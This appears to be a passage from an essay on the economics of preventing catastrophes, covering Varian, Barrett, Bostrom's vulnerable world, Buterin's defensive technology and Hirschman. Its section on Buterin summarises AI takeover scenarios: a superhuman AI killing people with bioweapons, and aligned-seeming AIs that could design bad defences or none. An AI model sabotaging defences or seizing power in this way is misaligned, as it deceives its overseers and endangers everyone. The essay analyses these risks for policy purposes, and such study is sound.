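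In a hypothetical group of 20 actors, such as laboratories or states, each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does in a given year is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 81.8 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 18.2 per cent. If one actor halves its own risk, the total falls only to 17.8 per cent. Even if that actor eliminated its risk, the other 19 would leave a 17.4 per cent chance. If all 20 halve their risks, the total falls to 9.5 per cent.

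Real actors are unlikely to be equally dangerous. The last column of the table starts from the same total, but one reckless actor has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 19 have 0.5 per cent each.

| Who halves their risk | Yearly chance of catastrophe, equal risks | Yearly chance of catastrophe, one reckless actor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| One ordinary actor | 17.8% | 18.0% |
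| The reckless actor | – | 13.6% |
| All 19 ordinary actors | – | 14.2% |
| All 20 | 9.5% | 9.4% |

When risks are unequal, the reckless actor can lower the total risk more by halving its own than the other 19 could by eliminating all of theirs. But safety spending tends to come from actors who are already careful, and they have the least risk left to remove.

The actors' risks may also be correlated. If all 20 rely on one safety method and all fail together in 1 per cent of years, the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 per cent a year. Correlation lowers the risk here because one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas it raised the risk for the ten hospitals with a shared security product because the worst outcome required all of them to fail. But if one actor then halves its own risk, the chance of a catastrophe stays the same, because the other 19 still fail in the same years.

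One actor's caution can also change the others' behaviour. In a race between developers, if it led each of the other 19 to raise its risk from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent, the whole gain would disappear. But if the actor published a method that halved everybody's risk, and everybody used it, the total risk would fall by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the actor halved only its own.

### Smallpox, ozone and asteroids

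Varian's three cases also apply to states, which have no government above them to make them pay for their common safety. The economist Scott Barrett uses the same distinction in his chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods.

Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. Smallpox had to disappear from every country, because one remaining outbreak could have spread it again. Defence against bioterrorism is similar, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Barrett expects states to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A stockpile may save many of a country's own citizens, but it does little to make an attack less likely.

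Protecting the ozone layer and the climate depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. When a country cuts its pollution, its industry's costs rise, so some production and pollution can move to countries that have not made cuts. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that did not join. Its members also agreed in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries and set no limits for more than 150 others.

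Barrett attributes much of the difference to how the treaties were designed. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, objects that the ozone problem was also much cheaper to solve. Manufacturers had inexpensive substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas replacing fossil fuels was costly. Cheap protection therefore saves money and makes cooperation easier.

Deflecting an asteroid needs only one successful effort. A state that could do it would save itself and everyone else, and its own benefit would easily justify the cost. Polio vaccines were similar, in that an American charity paid for research that then protected people around the world. But self-interest protects others in this way only when somebody able to pay is also in danger. Barrett cites an estimate that, in 2000, only 10 per cent of the world's health research money went to the 90 per cent of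 the disease burden that affects the poorest people.

Preventing a catastrophe that any of 20 actors could cause falls between the first two cases. If the actors pose equal risks, each one's effort matters about equally, but if one is far more dangerous than the rest, the outcome depends mostly on that actor and money spent on the others achieves little.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The number of actors may not stay at 20. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would have used one, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Nuclear weapons happen to be hard to build, but future inventions may be easier to misuse.

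His argument has four premises:

- If invention continues, it may eventually produce a technology that makes mass destruction very easy or gives powerful actors strong reasons to cause it.
- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from using such a technology.
- No world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

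Bostrom concludes that such a technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world first acquired far stronger policing, far stronger global governance or both. He does not claim to know that this "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also considers whether one careful actor could help. The answer depends on the kind of danger:

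| Danger | Bostrom's example | Effect of one actor's extra caution |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | The easy nuclear bomb | Almost none |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | A nuclear strike that prevents retaliation | Perhaps a little |
| Many small harms add up | Much more severe global warming | Almost none |
| A technology has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Useful, unless less careful actors follow |

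The first row is worse than the case with 20 actors because halving everyone's risk no longer halves the total risk. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a year. A catastrophe that year is then almost certain. If each person becomes half as likely to cause one, the chance is still 99.3 per cent.

A rich person's shelter or a company's firewall does nothing about the source of a civilization-wide catastrophe. Even a country's precautions would be inadequate if its neighbour took none, so Bostrom thinks other states would have grounds to object to a state that refused to police the dangerous technology. Limiting access to dangerous equipment can give partial protection. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. That would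 be much easier to police than the present market, in which some companies do not screen orders.

As a general solution, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. At $140 per person per year, one of the prices Bostrom assumes, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

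Bostrom acknowledges serious dangers. Surveillance could help a despot suppress a rebellion or help a majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. If the wrong ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no other country to learn a better way from. He does not decide whether the protection would justify these dangers.

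The arithmetic of the 20 actors also applies to the protector. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would have a 63 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. It would not be safe, though it might still be safer than 20 actors who together had an 18.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Harsh surveillance could also radicalise more people into wanting to cause destruction.

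Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear before giving anyone such powers, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a later government might switch it on for its own purposes. His argument is strongest for narrow controls on a few recognisably dangerous materials and machines, because such controls would do much less damage if misused.

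### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make the world harder to attack without giving a central authority more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and that people can choose to develop those faster. He also argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either war until the strongest side rules or a protector who never gives up power.

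Buterin applies this to AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the attacker's powers in the scenario grow enormously while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can install air filters and disease sensors in buildings. The defence would not have to be perfect, because a high chance of partial failure might deter a powerful AI from attacking.

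He gives rough figures for airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by another 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop measles spreading.

The figures are based on nearly everyone having the protection. Suppose an infected person would normally infect six others, and a set of devices makes its owner 18 times less likely to catch the disease. If a tenth of people own the devices, each infection still leads to about 5.4 others early in an outbreak. Ownership has to reach about 88 per cent before that number falls below one and the outbreak dies out. At lower levels of ownership, the owners would be much less likely to fall ill, but could still lose the nurses, drivers and power workers they depend on.

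Buterin wants defences like those of democratic Switzerland rather than the lords' castles of feudal Europe, and he favours cheap, open designs that people can make locally. He writes that such defences can save more than "a small community of hobbyists" only if the hostile AI does not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

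A reader's reply on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, points out that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one coalition and would also design the defences, so they could make bad ones or none. This is a strong objection to Buterin's use of the scenario, but not to his wider case for keeping several independent suppliers of defensive AI. A supplier can help to defend people even if it trails the leader by a few months, as long as the leader doesn't control it.

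*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an attacker can break the whole defence by winning in any one area that is sufficient for a takeover. If defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and physical attacks each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only about 73 per cent of the time. Spending everything on the defence that is easiest to sell to private customers would leave the other two as weak as before.

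Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, argues that safety is often a public good and that Buterin doesn't explain how to change markets so that companies supply enough of it. Nielsen points out that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines received almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He also doubts that people can easily classify technologies as defensive, since most can serve either side. AI that finds software flaws, for example, can help both attackers and defenders.

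There may be no defence against some technologies. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, cheap method that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. Filters and vaccines might protect against some recipes. Others, such as an easily made machine that copied itself and consumed everything around it, might be avoidable only if nobody discovers them. If such recipes exist, Buterin's approach is a good start but not enough.

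AI safety researchers raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, there may be no time to build all these defences, so governments also have to slow the dangerous technology. One of his two proposals in response is legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give Varian's home-computer owner a reason to spend more on protecting others, although few owners could pay for much of the damage.

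If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips might need fresh approval each week from three international bodies, and would stop working without it. Such control would be much narrower than watching every citizen, but it would still require a central authority. Buterin and Bostrom are closer here than their slogans suggest. Like Buterin, Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they counter.

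They differ mainly over whether affordable defences will exist against the worst inventions, which nobody can know in advance. Cleaner air and safer software would be useful even if no such invention ever appeared, while a global surveillance system could still do great harm. That is a good reason to build the defences first and reserve compulsory controls for dangers that the defences probably can't stop.

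### Whether protected people stop paying

These shared defences all need political support, and people who can protect themselves may lose interest in giving it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving a declining organisation or service (exit) from pressing for improvements (voice). If those who care most about quality leave first, the service loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

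Suppose 100 households vote on a flood wall that would cost each of them $400 a year and prevent $800 of damage a year to each. All of them vote for it. But if 55 households have already installed pumps that prevent $600 of their damage, the wall is worth only $200 a year to each of them, and it loses 55 to 45. The wall would still have prevented $47,000 of damage a year at a cost of $40,000.

The result changes if a flood would also cut the roads and the power supply, which pumps cannot prevent. If this would cost each household another $300 a year on average, the wall is worth $500 to a household with a pump, and everybody votes for it again. Private protection should therefore weaken support for shared protection less when a catastrophe would reach protected people too, provided they realise it. Shelters that made their owners feel safe without making them much safer would weaken that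 support the most.

The campaign against smallpox gives some evidence that protected countries contribute little. By the time it began, rich countries had eliminated the disease at home, though they still paid for vaccination. Barrett reports that eradication needed about $100 million in outside help and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States saved about $150 million a year, so it could have paid the full $100 million and recovered it within a year of success. Instead, the poor countries that still had smallpox paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. About a third of the outside help was compulsory. Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed.

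Rich countries behaved differently over the ozone layer. They stood to suffer most from its loss, partly because it thins more near the poles, and no country could protect only its own share. They agreed to pay poorer countries' extra costs. Hirschman's argument would predict this contrast, since rich countries had a partial exit from smallpox but none from ozone loss.

The smallpox and ozone cases are weak evidence, though. Ordinary free riding could explain the small contributions to smallpox eradication even if being protected had no effect, and cheap substitutes and trade restrictions helped the ozone treaty. Neither case shows anyone withdrawing support after buying protection.

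Private electricity, water and policing would allow a more direct test. Researchers could follow households before and after they bought a generator, dug a well or hired guards, and compare their votes and tax preferences with those of similar neighbours who had not. They would need to measure support for public services before the purchase, because people who already distrust those services are probably more likely to buy their own. Some buyers might even come to support the public service more strongly, if they learned from running a generator how expensive it is to manage without the grid.

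### What private protection can do for everyone else

Early buyers can make protection cheaper for later buyers. Suppose the price of an air filter falls by a fifth each time total production doubles. A filter that costs $1,000 when makers have produced 10,000 would cost about $260 once they had produced 640,000. The first buyers would have paid for much of what makers learned about producing filters more cheaply, even if those buyers only wanted to protect themselves.

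Knowledge spreads in the same way. Barrett cites an estimate that research in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a year, almost half as much as they received in official aid. In the smallpox campaign, each step taught health workers how to do the next one more cheaply. When a rich company or state spends money on filters, vaccines or safer software, the total benefit could therefore be far larger than the reduction in its own risk. The benefit is smaller when the buyer keeps the method secret, or when skilled labour is the scarce input, because early buyers may drive up its price.

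Private protection can also help after a disaster. Most people would survive an event that only just met Bostrom's threshold, and they would recover faster if some places still had working power, food production and medicine. If ten refuges each had an independent one-in-two chance of surviving, the chance that none survived would be about 0.1 per cent, but they might all fail together if they depended on the same imported parts or the same AI model.

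Refuges don't make the catastrophe less likely, and they could make it more likely if their owners also control dangerous technology. Suppose the head of a laboratory is considering a project that is worth $500,000 to them but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost them the equivalent of $100 million. Their expected loss is $1 million, so they don't go ahead. If a refuge would cut their loss in a catastrophe to $20 million, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and they go ahead, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

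A refuge that only keeps its owner alive does not help outsiders. A family with a year's food can wait out a disaster, but restarting a region's water supply takes engineers, spare parts and a source of power. Few private buyers would pay to keep all of these ready, because most of the benefit would go to strangers.
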